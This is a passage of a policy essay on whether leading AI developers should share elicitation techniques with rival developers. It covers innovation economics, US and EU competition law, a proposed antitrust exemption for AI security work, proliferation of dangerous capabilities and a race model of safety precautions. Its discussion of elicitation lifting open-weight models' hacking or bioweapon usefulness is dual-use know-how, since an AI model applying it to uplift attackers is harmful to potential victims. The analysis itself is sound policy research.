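where π is the leader's profit as a share of the industry's revenue and c measures competition between level firms, from 0.5 (full collusion) to 1 (none). Take π = 0.5 and c = 1. Without copying, each level firm innovates at a rate of 1 and the laggard at 0.41. The industry is level 17% of the time, and its best technology advances 0.34 times per period. If h rises to 0.5, the level firms' rate falls to 0.62 and the laggard's own research to 0.16. Yet the best technology now advances 0.43 times per period, because the industry is level 35% of the time.

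So easier copying can reduce every firm's research effort and still speed up progress. But this result depends on the strong assumption that a rival automatically learns the previous step whenever the leader moves ahead again. Under that assumption, a leader gains nothing by innovating, and only firms that are level with each other advance the technology, but leading AI developers keep improving their models while they are ahead.

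Aghion and colleagues tested the model on 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how low the industry's profit margins were. Innovation rose with competition until margins reached about 5%, then fell as competition increased further. The pattern held when they used privatizations, the European single market and antitrust actions to isolate changes in competition that innovation had not caused.

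Industries whose firms had similar productivity innovated more at every level of competition. This is only a correlation, but it favors the view that closing gaps is good for innovation. More competitive industries also had wider productivity gaps, apparently because firms that innovate to escape their rivals sometimes pull ahead. If AI developers behaved the same way, a pool of shared techniques that brought them level would start a new contest for the lead, and the gaps might reopen.

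Akcigit and Ates (2020) use a related framework to explain why American industries have become more concentrated and less dynamic. They mainly blame a slowdown in the spread of knowledge from leading firms to the rest. When laggards can't learn from leaders, they put less pressure on them, and over time the leaders have less reason to experiment. This is the best economic argument for pooling, because under this account the leaders' own research benefits too. The evidence is indirect, since it comes largely from how well a model fits economy-wide trends.

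It is also unclear whether AI has the same problem. Near followers reach the leaders' earlier scores within three to eight months, which is fast compared with most industries. If only a few companies can compete at the frontier, the cost of computing power is probably a bigger reason than slow diffusion.

### The objection from incentives

In *Intellectual Property Rights Policy, Competition and Innovation*, Acemoglu and Akcigit (2012) drop the assumption that leaders gain nothing from further research. In their model, leaders invest to widen their lead because a wider lead earns higher profits. The investment is worth less if a follower can soon copy the result.

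The simplest version of their model has two firms that are at most two steps apart. A policy sets η, the rate at which a leader's patent protection ends and its rival draws level for free. If η is the same at every gap, research falls more the further behind a firm is. It falls by η for a firm one step ahead, 2η for level firms, 3η for a firm one step behind and 4η for a firm two steps behind.

The result changes if the policy depends on the gap. A firm one step ahead then does an amount of research that varies with

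η₁ − 2η₂,

where η₁ applies to leads of one step and η₂ to leads of two. Making small leads easier to copy increases this firm's research, because it wants to reach the safer position further ahead. Making large leads easier to copy discourages it.

Acemoglu and Akcigit then built a model of a whole economy, with parameters chosen to give plausible growth. The economy grows by 1.86% a year under full patent protection, and weakening protection equally for every leader never makes people better off. The best policy that varies protection with the size of the lead raises growth to 2.04%, with fewer people working in research. Under this policy, protection lasts about 17 months on average for a leader one step ahead, about 12 years for one two steps ahead, and forever for anyone further ahead. This goes against the natural idea that policy should weaken the most dominant firms first.

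In that version, a follower catches up completely with a single innovation. In another version, followers close the gap one step at a time. This fits elicitation better, since a good harness doesn't turn a follower's model into a leader's. In this second version, the best uniform policy cuts the average protection from 50 years to 9. Growth falls from 2.5% to 2.3%, but people are still better off, because many more industries have close competitors and therefore lower prices. A policy that protects larger leads for longer brings growth back to 2.5%.

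Compulsory licensing, where a follower pays a fee to use the leader's technology, follows the same pattern. Growth is 2.1% when all followers pay the same fee. Growth returns to 2.5% when the fee rises with the size of the gap, so that a follower five steps behind pays more than twice as much as one two steps behind. Voluntary licenses would not replace this policy, because a leader would lose more from each license than the follower would gain.

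These growth rates can't be transferred to AI because the model assumes that a typical innovation improves productivity by 5% and that each industry produces one about every three years. The pattern is more useful, since it held up when Acemoglu and Akcigit varied their main assumptions. It suggests that developers at similar technical levels can share freely without slowing innovation much, and that distant laggards should pay more for access. An organizer who wanted the pool to help the weakest companies most would probably charge them less.

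### Evidence from research consortia

Branstetter and Sakakibara's *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* studies company research consortia formed with Japanese government sponsorship between 1980 and 1992, using data on about 145 of them. Officials at the Japanese patent office identified the technologies each consortium was meant to advance. The researchers counted members' patents in those technologies before, during and after the project, and compared them with the patents of similar firms that had not joined.

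Members did much better than non-members in the simpler comparisons. In the strictest comparison, which controlled for permanent differences between firms and between projects, the gain was only about 5%, measured by patents taken out in the United States.

Consortia did better when the members already worked on similar technologies. A firm whose patents were about 0.2 closer to the other members' on a scale from 0 to 1 (a typical difference between consortia) later took out roughly a quarter more patents. Consortia also did better with basic research than with applied research. Rivalry between members in the product market seemed to do some harm, but that result disappeared in the strictest tests. Budget size made little measurable difference, perhaps because the figures for each member's share were guesses.

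For most of the period, the government required firms to assign patents from the joint work to the consortium. The members' advantage in patenting leveled off or shrank between the fourth and eighth years, when most projects were ending, and then grew strongly. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that some members held back useful discoveries until they could patent them in their own names. Interviews also showed that firms often ran a parallel project of their own when a technology looked commercially promising. AI companies could hold back discoveries more easily, because a harness improvement needs no patent and outsiders can't see when a company made it.

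This study provides little evidence about who gains most, because it adjusts for how strong each firm was beforehand but doesn't report separate results for strong and weak members. The firms that joined also tended to have good research departments. Amoroso and Vannuccini (2019) address the question more directly. They matched publicly funded research projects and proposals with data on the world's biggest corporate spenders on research. Projects with one of these companies on the team were more likely to win funding, but once funded, they produced fewer patents and publications than other projects. One explanation they consider is that unequal partners differ in how well they can capture the knowledge a project creates. Another possibility is that big companies keep more of their results secret, which would lower both counts even if the research went well.

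### What carries over to elicitation know-how

The argument about incentives is weaker when companies share only elicitation techniques. In the growth models, a follower copies the technology that gives the leader its profits. A pool of elicitation techniques would leave each company's weights private, so a leader that trained a better model would still have a better product to sell. If the pool did weaken incentives, it would mainly reduce research on elicitation, which costs very little compared with training. The argument is stronger for specialized agents, where much of the product's value may lie in the tools and code around the model. A company that had spent two years building a harness for chemists would have good reason to stop developing it if it had to share the next version.

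Once a pool gives members full access to each other's harnesses, β, the fraction of one member's gain that reaches another, depends on how well the technique works on a different model. In most of the harness transfers with a clear gain to carry over, the receiving model got more than half of the source model's gain. If cost savings carry over about as well, joint research on harnesses could exceed what the members would do separately. Fine-tuning recipes are less promising, since some had almost no effect outside the model family they came from. With a spillover that low, the 1988 model predicts that members would do more research separately than jointly.

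A pool would raise β most for techniques that are still private, but members would be most tempted to withhold those, as the Japanese firms apparently did.

Elicitation know-how is of little use without a capable model, so sharing it has limited benefits for competition. A distant laggard could receive every shared technique and still have nothing that the leaders' customers would buy. It might also cut its own research while it waited for the next release of techniques, and so lose some of the absorptive capacity it needs to use them. The economic case for sharing is better when a near follower's model falls just short of what customers in some specialized field will accept. A shared tool could then give those customers a second supplier, and the leader would have to lower its price or improve its product.

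## When competition law counts help to followers as a benefit

American and European competition law both count help to a rival as a benefit if it brings buyers lower prices, better products or more choice. Competition authorities hope for such gains, for example a second supplier where customers had only one. Helping the rival is not enough by itself, and the companies in the pool may have to prove that buyers gain.

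### The American test

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms, as Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. A pool of techniques would normally fall under the rule of reason, because companies that show each other how their harnesses work are not fixing prices or limiting output.

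The Supreme Court set out the usual order of proof in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018).

1. The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms consumers in a particular market.
2. The companies must then show that the agreement also benefits competition.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could reasonably have achieved the same benefit with less harm to competition.

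Help to a follower can matter at the first two steps. If the pool has turned a near follower into a serious competitor, the plaintiff will find it harder to show that buyers are worse off. If the plaintiff still shows some harm, the companies can cite the stronger competitor as a benefit. The follower's own profit does not count at either step. The Supreme Court has held since the 1960s that antitrust law protects competition, not individual competitors, so helping a distant follower that still has nothing to sell does little for the pool's legal case.

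The benefit may also have to occur in the same market as the harm. American courts disagree about whether gains for customers in one market can make up for harm to customers in another. If a pool made chemistry agents cheaper but coding agents more expensive, its members could not count on the first effect to excuse the second.

The experiments on harnesses would only weakly support the companies' case, because they measure success rates and a court would want evidence about prices and customers. Testimony from a buyer who had rejected the follower's agent and now uses it as leverage in negotiations with the leader would be stronger evidence than another benchmark. The companies would also have to show how the follower would have done without the pool.

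### What the research statute adds

In 1984 Congress passed a law to encourage joint research, and in 1993 it extended the law to joint production. The law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures. A plaintiff who wins an antitrust case normally collects three times its losses, but it can collect only its actual losses if the venture's members notify the authorities within 90 days of signing their agreement. Felstead thinks that well-drafted AI safety projects could qualify, because the law's definition of a joint venture covers experiments, the testing of prototypes and the exchange of research information.

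One of the Act's exclusions covers agreements that require members to share developments that did not come out of the venture. A joint project by three companies to build a new harness therefore fits the Act well, but a requirement that each share the harness it already has probably does not. Followers stand to gain most clearly from existing harnesses, because the leaders already use them, so the Act gives its firmest protection to pools whose benefit to followers is harder to demonstrate.

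A pool could avoid this by making contributions voluntary, though members could then more easily withhold their best work. Falling outside the Act wouldn't by itself make a pool illegal. Courts would still usually judge it under the rule of reason, but it would face triple damages if it lost.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) argues that the notification procedure may not suit AI, because researchers who find a new danger need to call their counterparts at another company that day, without a contract. This objection is fair for urgent warnings but weaker for a harness library, which would run for years and need written access rules anyway.

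Economists' arguments about spillovers support this special treatment. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, made these arguments to the American agencies, but added the condition that a joint venture should not needlessly restrain competition in the resulting products. A follower's gain is one such spillover, but a court would still ask whether any of it reached customers.

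### The European test

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also bans agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts those that meet four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. It must give consumers a fair share of the benefit. It must not impose restrictions that aren't needed to achieve that benefit, and it must not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned. A competition authority has to prove that the agreement restricts competition, and the companies then have to prove that it meets all four conditions.

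Companies can avoid that work if they qualify for the EU's block exemption for research and development, which has applied since July 2023. If the partners compete with each other, their combined share of the relevant markets may not exceed 25%. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together would almost certainly exceed that in any sensible market for frontier models. A pool of several near followers might stay under the limit and get the safe harbor, while a pool that includes a leader would more likely need its own assessment.

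The regulation also requires that every partner get full access to the final results, for further research and for commercial use. Partners may charge each other for access, but not so much that the price keeps any of them out. A weak firm that joins therefore has a strong claim on the results, but the regulation does not require the group to admit it. The European Commission can, however, withdraw the exemption if the project substantially limits outsiders' ability to do research in the same field.

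The Commission's 2023 horizontal guidelines describe how companies should assess their own agreements when these exceed the 25% limit. According to the guidelines, as quoted by Felstead, joint research is most likely to bring progress when partners contribute "complementary skills, assets or activities." Moonshot could cite its own harness and research staff as contributions. A distant laggard that only received techniques would contribute little, so including it would weaken this argument for the pool.

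"Consumers" here means the direct and indirect users of the products, and their share of the benefit must at least make up for any harm the agreement does them. Joint research that cuts the leaders' costs will lower prices for customers only if the leaders still have to compete for them. A stronger follower makes that competition more likely, so its improvement can help justify the pool even though it isn't a benefit in its own right. The companies would have to show what the gain is, how the agreement causes it, how large it is and when buyers will receive it.

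### The state of American guidance

From 2000 to 2024, American companies could consult federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew them in December 2024 without issuing a replacement. Felstead reports that the agencies said the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and no longer reflected how the law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, voted against the withdrawal.

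On February 23, 2026, the two agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance. They asked for comments by April 24 and listed information and data sharing among the possible topics. In the announcement, Ferguson accused the previous leadership of acting "entirely out of spite and resentment." According to ProMarket, the inquiry suggests that the agencies have some sympathy for cooperation within an industry on hard technical problems.

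Several of the comments bear on pools. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favors light regulation, asked specifically for guidance on AI safety and security. a16z (2026), a venture capital firm that invests in many small technology companies, argued that unclear rules hurt such companies most, since an investigation can ruin them even if their conduct was lawful. The argument serves a16z's interests, but it is plausible. A follower with two lawyers may decline to join a pool that a leader with two hundred would join, and legal uncertainty would then shift the pool's benefits towards the leaders.

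The agencies were still revising the guidelines on July 1, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Just Security reported in early August that they had issued no guidance on collaboration over AI security risks, and antitrust experts were still asking for it in mid-November. Until the agencies issue guidance, a company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter or the FTC for an advisory opinion on a specific plan. These often take months, which is too slow for an urgent warning but tolerable for a library that would take as long to set up.

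### Three ways to run a harness library

Suppose three leaders build a library of harnesses for designing chemical reactions, and chemical companies will pay only for an agent that succeeds at least 55% of the time. The success rates below come from the chemistry tests by Ye and colleagues. GPT-5.6 Sol represents all three leaders' models, DeepSeek V4 Pro represents a near follower's, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B represents a distant laggard's.

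| Arrangement | Each leader | Near follower | Distant laggard | Acceptable suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No library | 50% | 31% | 16% | 0 |
| Leaders only | 66% | 31% | 16% | 3 |
| Near follower admitted | 66% | 56% | 16% | 4 |
| Open release | 66% | 56% | 48% | 4 |

Open release carries the least antitrust risk because the leaders exclude nobody and exchange nothing that the public can't also see. Buyers get a fourth supplier, and since anyone can rent a leader's model and run the library on it, small software companies could sell chemistry agents too. Under competition law, the near follower's 25-point gain counts as a substantial benefit. The distant laggard's 32-point gain doesn't count yet, because the laggard triples its success rate without becoming a supplier.

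Admitting the near follower gives buyers the same four suppliers but needs more care, because the members would exchange confidential information, some of which would reveal costs. A harness that generates a hundred answers and picks the best is hard to judge without knowing what it costs to run, but the research statute does not protect exchanges of cost information that the venture doesn't need. The members could share code and success rates and let each company measure the computing cost itself.

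Too many members can also be a problem. Under the old American guidelines, the agencies would not normally challenge joint research for reducing competition in innovation if at least three independent groups outside it were able and willing to do similar work. A pool of only the three leaders might have met that standard, because Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Amazon would all have been outside it. If those four joined, there might be nobody left to develop a different approach. Members could reduce this risk by staying free to build and sell their own harnesses.

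In the leaders-only pool, buyers have three acceptable suppliers where they had none. If a court compares this pool with having no library at all, the pool looks good for consumers. But an excluded near follower could argue at the third step of the rule of reason that the leaders could have achieved the same gains, and given buyers a fourth supplier, by admitting it. The other two arrangements are not open to that argument, so the pool that does most to keep dangerous techniques from spreading is also the most exposed to a charge of exclusion.

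### Whether the leaders may keep followers out

A single leader can usually keep its harness secret. American courts rarely make a company help its rivals, partly to protect its incentive to invest. They look harder at agreements among competitors about whom to exclude.

The case that most helps an excluded follower is *Associated Press v. United States* (1945). The AP was a cooperative of more than a thousand newspapers that shared their news reports. Its bylaws made it much harder for a paper to join if it competed with an existing member, unless that member waived its objection. The Supreme Court found this illegal even though newspapers could buy news from other agencies. A pool in which Anthropic could veto its closest competitor's membership would look similar enough to raise concern.

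The leaders would prefer to rely on *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985). About a hundred office supply retailers ran a purchasing cooperative that expelled one of its members. The Supreme Court refused to treat the expulsion as automatically illegal because the plaintiff had not shown that the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something a retailer needed to compete. The Court reasoned that cooperatives need membership rules and that many such rules make them work better.

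A federal appeals court went further in a 1994 credit card case. Visa, then a joint venture of thousands of banks, had refused to admit Sears, which owned the rival Discover card. The court ruled for Visa because Sears could compete with its own card and had not shown that its exclusion harmed consumers. A leading AI developer could make the same argument for excluding Moonshot, which has its own model and harness.

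For general coding, the evidence favors the leaders. DeepSeek got better results with a free harness than with Claude Code or Codex, so a follower would struggle to argue that the leaders' coding harnesses are essential. The chemistry example is also weaker for the follower than it looks, because Moonshot's Kimi K3 wrote the harnesses in those tests. If a near follower's own model can produce a comparable tool, the leaders aren't withholding something the follower needs. The follower's case would be stronger for a harness that people had spent years developing, with practice data that nobody else has.

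Leaders who exclude followers want to show that the library gives outsiders little they couldn't get elsewhere, because exclusion then does little harm. But if the techniques are easy to replace, admitting followers also does little good, so leaders who want legal credit for admitting them need to show the opposite.

European law raises similar questions. Leaders over the 25% limit would have to prove that excluding followers was indispensable to the library's benefits and that enough competition remained. That burden of proof would probably make a closed pool harder to defend in Europe than in the United States.

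### Safety as a defense

The leaders would likely argue that they kept the library closed because its contents are dangerous. That may well be true of a harness that finds security holes, but it is less convincing for one that designs ordinary chemical reactions. Even where the danger is real, a court applying the rule of reason may not accept it as a defense.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that bidding on price would lead to cheap, unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because Congress had decided in favor of competition, and companies could not justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself was harmful. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust specialists,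 thinks the case arguably rules out accepting any loss of competition in exchange for safety. Just Security also concedes that public safety arguments do badly under the rule of reason.

How the leaders phrase their reason for excluding a company could therefore matter a great deal. Courts would probably reject "We excluded Moonshot because a stronger Moonshot would be dangerous," since that is an argument against competition. American courts regularly accept arguments about making a venture work, such as "We excluded companies that could not keep the code secure, because members would otherwise have contributed nothing." Giving this second reason would also commit the leaders to admitting any follower that meets the security standard.

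Such a standard would need to be objective. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a heater manufacturer complained that a gas industry association, whose members included its competitors, had used arbitrary tests to deny its product a seal of approval. Gas companies then refused to supply fuel for it. The Supreme Court let the lawsuit proceed. Another contributor to the survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. An outside auditor with published criteria would be a better judge of a follower's security than a committee of the leaders' own staff.

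European law is slightly more permissive. The EU's top court held in *Wouters* (2002) that the Dutch bar could forbid lawyers from partnering with accountants, because the rule was reasonably necessary for the proper practice of law. In 2023 the court made clear that this reasoning does not apply to agreements whose object is to restrict competition. The leading AI developers also have no public authority to regulate their industry, as the Dutch bar did. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* suggests that the Commission's competition enforcers would start from the view that competition makes AI safer, which is the opposite of the leading developers' view.

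If the leaders lost in court, safety could be worse off than if they had never formed the pool. Courts often remedy illegal exclusion by ordering the group to admit outsiders on fair terms, as they did with the AP. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Antitrust and National Security* warns that familiar remedies such as compulsory data sharing may have unintended effects on national security. A judge could probably attach security conditions to an order to admit outsiders, but the leaders would no longer control who joined.

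### The Banks and Schiff bill

On July 23, 2026, Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Adam Schiff introduced a bill to give AI companies a limited antitrust exemption, with a companion bill in the House. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff presented it mainly as a way to stop foreign companies from copying American models, in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), but its terms are broader. Under the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), companies could exchange "information or assistance" to evaluate or test for a list of serious risks, including help with biological or cyber weapons and loss of human control over AI. Assistance includes software, data and staff, so a harness built to test hacking ability would easily fit.

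The exemption comes with conditions that matter for followers.

- The companies must prove that they acted in good faith and exclusively for security, with at most an insubstantial part of their action serving other purposes.
- A company that receives help is exempt only if it uses the help for security and has reasonable internal controls to limit other uses.
- The exemption for sharing does not permit boycotts, monopolization, or exchanges of price or cost information.
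- The Attorney General can seek an injunction, and the exemption gives no protection against one if the sharing is likely to increase the listed risks overall.

Under the second condition, a follower could run the leaders' hacking harness on its own model to test how dangerous it was, but would lose the exemption if it then put the harness into its coding product. These two uses are fairly easy to separate for a narrow tool, but not for a better way of managing long contexts, because an engineer who has learned the method can't forget it when she returns to the product team. If the controls worked perfectly, the pool would improve the follower's safety tests but not its competitive position. The bill therefore protects sharing only if most of the benefit that competition law would count does not occur.

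The bill would also give the leaders little protection if they shut followers out. An excluded company could still sue, and the leaders could not rely on the exemption if a court found that they had organized a boycott. The bill barely covers open release, because nobody can make the public use a harness only for security, though open release has little need for an exemption.

The bill treats catching up by Chinese followers as a possible danger. Its list of risks includes AI that a Chinese entity trains or develops in a way that seriously threatens national security, although the bill covers only entities that the Chinese state owns, controls or directs. Whether Moonshot, Z.ai or DeepSeek would count is debatable. If one did, the Attorney General could use its admission to a pool as grounds for an injunction. The government could then stop the project because of an improvement that a competition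 economist would count as a benefit.

An earlier version from June, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), gave the authorities more discretion. Either the Attorney General or the FTC could have removed the protection by determining that companies were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts." The July text omits that phrase and gives the FTC no role. The agencies could have challenged a leaders-only pool more easily under the June version.

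### The dispute over an exemption

When OpenAI disclosed its safety work with Anthropic and Google in September 2026, it said the cooperation needed no antitrust exemption. The law mostly supports this view when it comes to sharing techniques. The rule of reason can already permit joint research, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without special protection.

Just Security argues that companies still hold back. It says that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust worries in private meetings. It also quotes Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, and who testified that antitrust concerns had kept the group's members from even discussing how to counter the copying of their models. The International Center for Law & Economics cites Felstead's suggestion that legal fears may explain why the 2025 joint evaluations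 covered only models already on sale.

These accounts come largely from people who want the law changed. Just Security's contributors worked on an earlier version of the proposal and advised the bill's sponsors. They acknowledge that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. For elicitation techniques, commercial pressure seems the more likely obstacle. A company that keeps its best harness secret to protect its sales would still do so under any exemption, though it could no longer cite competition law as a reason.

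As precedent, the supporters rely on the agencies' 2014 announcement that antitrust law should not stop companies from warning each other about cyberattacks, and on the exemption Congress passed a year later. According to Just Security, the statute may have changed little about what was legal but made companies much more confident. The comparison works well for warnings, because telling a rival about a suspicious account doesn't improve its product. Sharing a good harness does, so Congress would have more reason to be careful with harnesses.

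Smaller companies might gain something from the bill, because the proposed exemption would apply to any company, whether or not it belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. The forum has no startups among its members, and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, isn't a member either. Google has endorsed the bill, saying it would help companies work together on standards and benchmarks.

Senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. By autumn the debate had moved to a much broader exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for it so that they could slow development together. The headline indicates that the administration saw this as an attempt by the largest companies to protect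 their position. Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Most of this criticism concerns agreements to slow down, which limit what customers can buy. It is also somewhat persuasive against a leaders-only pool, because legal protection for the three largest developers could help them stay ahead of everyone else, but it is very weak against a pool that admits followers.

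The lawsuit that four people filed on September 18 in federal court in California also doesn't challenge technique sharing. The plaintiffs, three of them lawyers, want to represent everyone affected by a slowdown. According to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Collusion?*, they claim that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company formed an illegal agreement when their leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's call to coordinate the pace of development. No court has accepted the claim. The case could still affect a technique pool, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents, and records of the companies' technical meetings might be used as evidence of what else they discussed.

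The U.S. Chamber of Commerce surveyed antitrust specialists about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a special statute to exempt such conduct but thought guidance from the agencies would help, and several suggested business review letters. For a harness library, a review letter seems better than an exemption because the leaders could submit the actual membership rules and learn whether the Justice Department would object. However, a favorable letter would not stop an excluded follower from suing.

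### The nearest decisions

No competition authority appears to have ruled on joint elicitation research. Law360 reports that a senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether such collaborations were a problem. The closest decisions concern car makers, which, like AI developers, had to work on a shared technical problem while competing for customers.

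In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest American car manufacturers, alleging that they had used a joint research program on pollution controls to delay the technology. The program included an agreement to share patents. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. As part of the settlement, the government sought to spread the technology more widely by requiring them to license the patents free of charge to anyone who asked.

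In 2021, the European Commission penalized one part of a collaboration between carmakers and accepted others. It fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission also told the companies that other parts of their cooperation raised no concerns, including the joint development of software to control the dose of the cleaning fluid. A shared harness is much more like the dosing software than the agreement to hold back, at least while each AI developer remains free to build a better one.

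## Why safety advocates may see the same spread as a danger

A second supplier gives criminals a choice of hacking agents, just as it gives other buyers a choice of chemistry agents. Safety advocates have two objections to helping followers catch up, which people often treat as one. The first is *proliferation*, an increase in the number of actors with a dangerous capability. The second is *race dynamics*, the pressure on rival developers to spend less time or money on safety because others are close behind or ahead.

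Either danger can arise without the other. If a distant laggard gets a harness that makes its model good at hacking, more people can break into networks, but no leader will rush its next model in response. If two leaders swap methods and end up level, both already had the dangerous capabilities, but each may now feel that it can't spare another month for testing.

### More actors with a dangerous capability

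The proliferation argument needs four premises.

1. Good elicitation can make a follower's model dangerous when it otherwise wouldn't be.
2. The follower, or whoever gets the techniques from it, would not soon have found equally good ones anyway.
3. At least one of the people who gain the capability would do harm with it.
4. Defenders could have made use of the time that the pool costs them.

It is hard to rule out that better elicitation would make an existing model dangerous. METR founder Beth Barnes told 80,000 Hours that this was true of the models of early 2025, because later advances in harnesses or fine-tuning might change what they could do. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) cites research in which elicitation improved models as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. Even a harness that only makes a model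 more reliable would help an attacker who can't risk failing often.

Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek have all published weights, so anyone who obtained a pool's harness could attach it to one of their models. The number of new actors therefore depends less on how many companies join than on whether the harness leaks. If each member independently had a 5% chance a year of losing it to a thief or a departing employee, a pool of three would have a 14% annual chance of at least one leak, and a pool of seven would have a 30% chance. The 5% is invented, but because one leak is enough, the security of the weakest member matters to all of them.

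A leaked coding harness would do little damage, since good ones are already free. A harness built for hacking or planning biological experiments could do much more damage. Companies that pool techniques for safety testing would have the most use for these more dangerous harnesses, because they test for those dangers.

The value of a delay depends on how defenders use it. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, suggest that leaders could use their more advanced models to build defensive tools, such as tools that find security holes before weaker models can exploit them. If a pool cut a follower's lag in some hacking skill from six months to five, defenders would lose one of their six months. Heim and Pilz are less hopeful about biology, where attackers may keep the advantage even when defenders have better models. An extra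 month may not produce a defense there, but governments could use it to restrict irresponsible actors' access to computing power.

### Who has made this charge

Hardly anyone seems to have made the proliferation argument specifically against pooling elicitation techniques. It is mostly an inference from general arguments about the spread of AI capabilities, and people who have written directly about elicitation are divided.

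Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, comes closest to stating this view directly. In *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* (2025), he argues that developers move on to new models before anyone has found out what the old ones can do. He would like researchers to measure this hidden ability, but he calls such work "directly capabilities relevant", since a technique that strengthens a weak model would probably work on newer ones too. In the discussion under the post, he says that evaluators such as METR face a bad choice between missing what a model can do, which creates false confidence, and doing competitive elicitation work in public.

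Several people who replied to Alfour doubted that much ability was hidden. One noted that METR had put a lot of effort into its harnesses and gained less than it would have by waiting six months for the leaders' next round of training. Another thought hidden ability had probably not grown recently, but found it plausible that a decent amount of elicitation could make a model much more useful to someone building a biological weapon. If so, models with published weights are more dangerous than they look. Alfour's complaint is also about public work, so a pool that kept its harnesses private would avoid part of it.

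Government evaluators want more sharing. The AI Security Institute calls for common tools and shared practices across the safety, security and capabilities communities, with places to exchange results "responsibly". In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union, published advice on elicitation for outside testers. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends, for example, using most of the questions for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final score. A criminal would learn almost nothing from that advice, so a government could consistently publish it while refusing to publish a hacking harness.

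Barnes has moved towards openness. She used to think publishing the weights of a very capable model was too dangerous because nobody could undo it. By the time of the interview, she gave more weight to the safety research that outsiders had done with open models, and she had grown skeptical of companies that each believe they are the only responsible one. She compared them with the Manhattan Project, where, as she tells it, officials used secrecy to sideline scientists with ethical concerns, while the project's director assumed the Soviet Union had no uranium. Her argument is a good reason to distrust a leading developer that cites safety whenever it wants to keep a secret, but a weaker one for giving a rival a harness for hacking, since people can oversee a company without having its tools.

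### How the race model works

The argument about race dynamics would hold even if every developer kept its models away from criminals. It requires that the leader has a lead it could use for safety work, that the pool shrinks this lead, that the leader would rather drop some precautions than risk coming second, and that those precautions would have prevented a disaster.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put this into a small mathematical model, which a journal published in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is

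c − s,

and the team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

How much a team will risk to win depends on its hostility to the other teams, which the paper calls enmity (e). A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

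Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would give it an expected value of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It therefore has no reason to cut its safety as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ / e.

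The leader wants its AI to work, so it takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the second team to overtake it. In equilibrium, its safety is Δ / e, capped at 1.

Dropping every precaution raises a team's score by exactly one, so Δ is the lead as a fraction of the time a team could save that way. If full precautions take ten months and the leader is four months ahead, Δ is 0.4. With hostility at 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.4 / 0.8, or 50%. A shared technique that halves the lead lowers Δ to 0.2 and, if hostility stays the same, the leader's safety to 25%.

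| Situation | Lead | Hostility | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 4 months | 0.8 | 50% | 50% |
| Sharing halves the lead | 2 months | 0.8 | 25% | 75% |
| Sharing costs one month | 3 months | 0.8 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Sharing halves the lead and hostility | 2 months | 0.4 | 50% | 50% |
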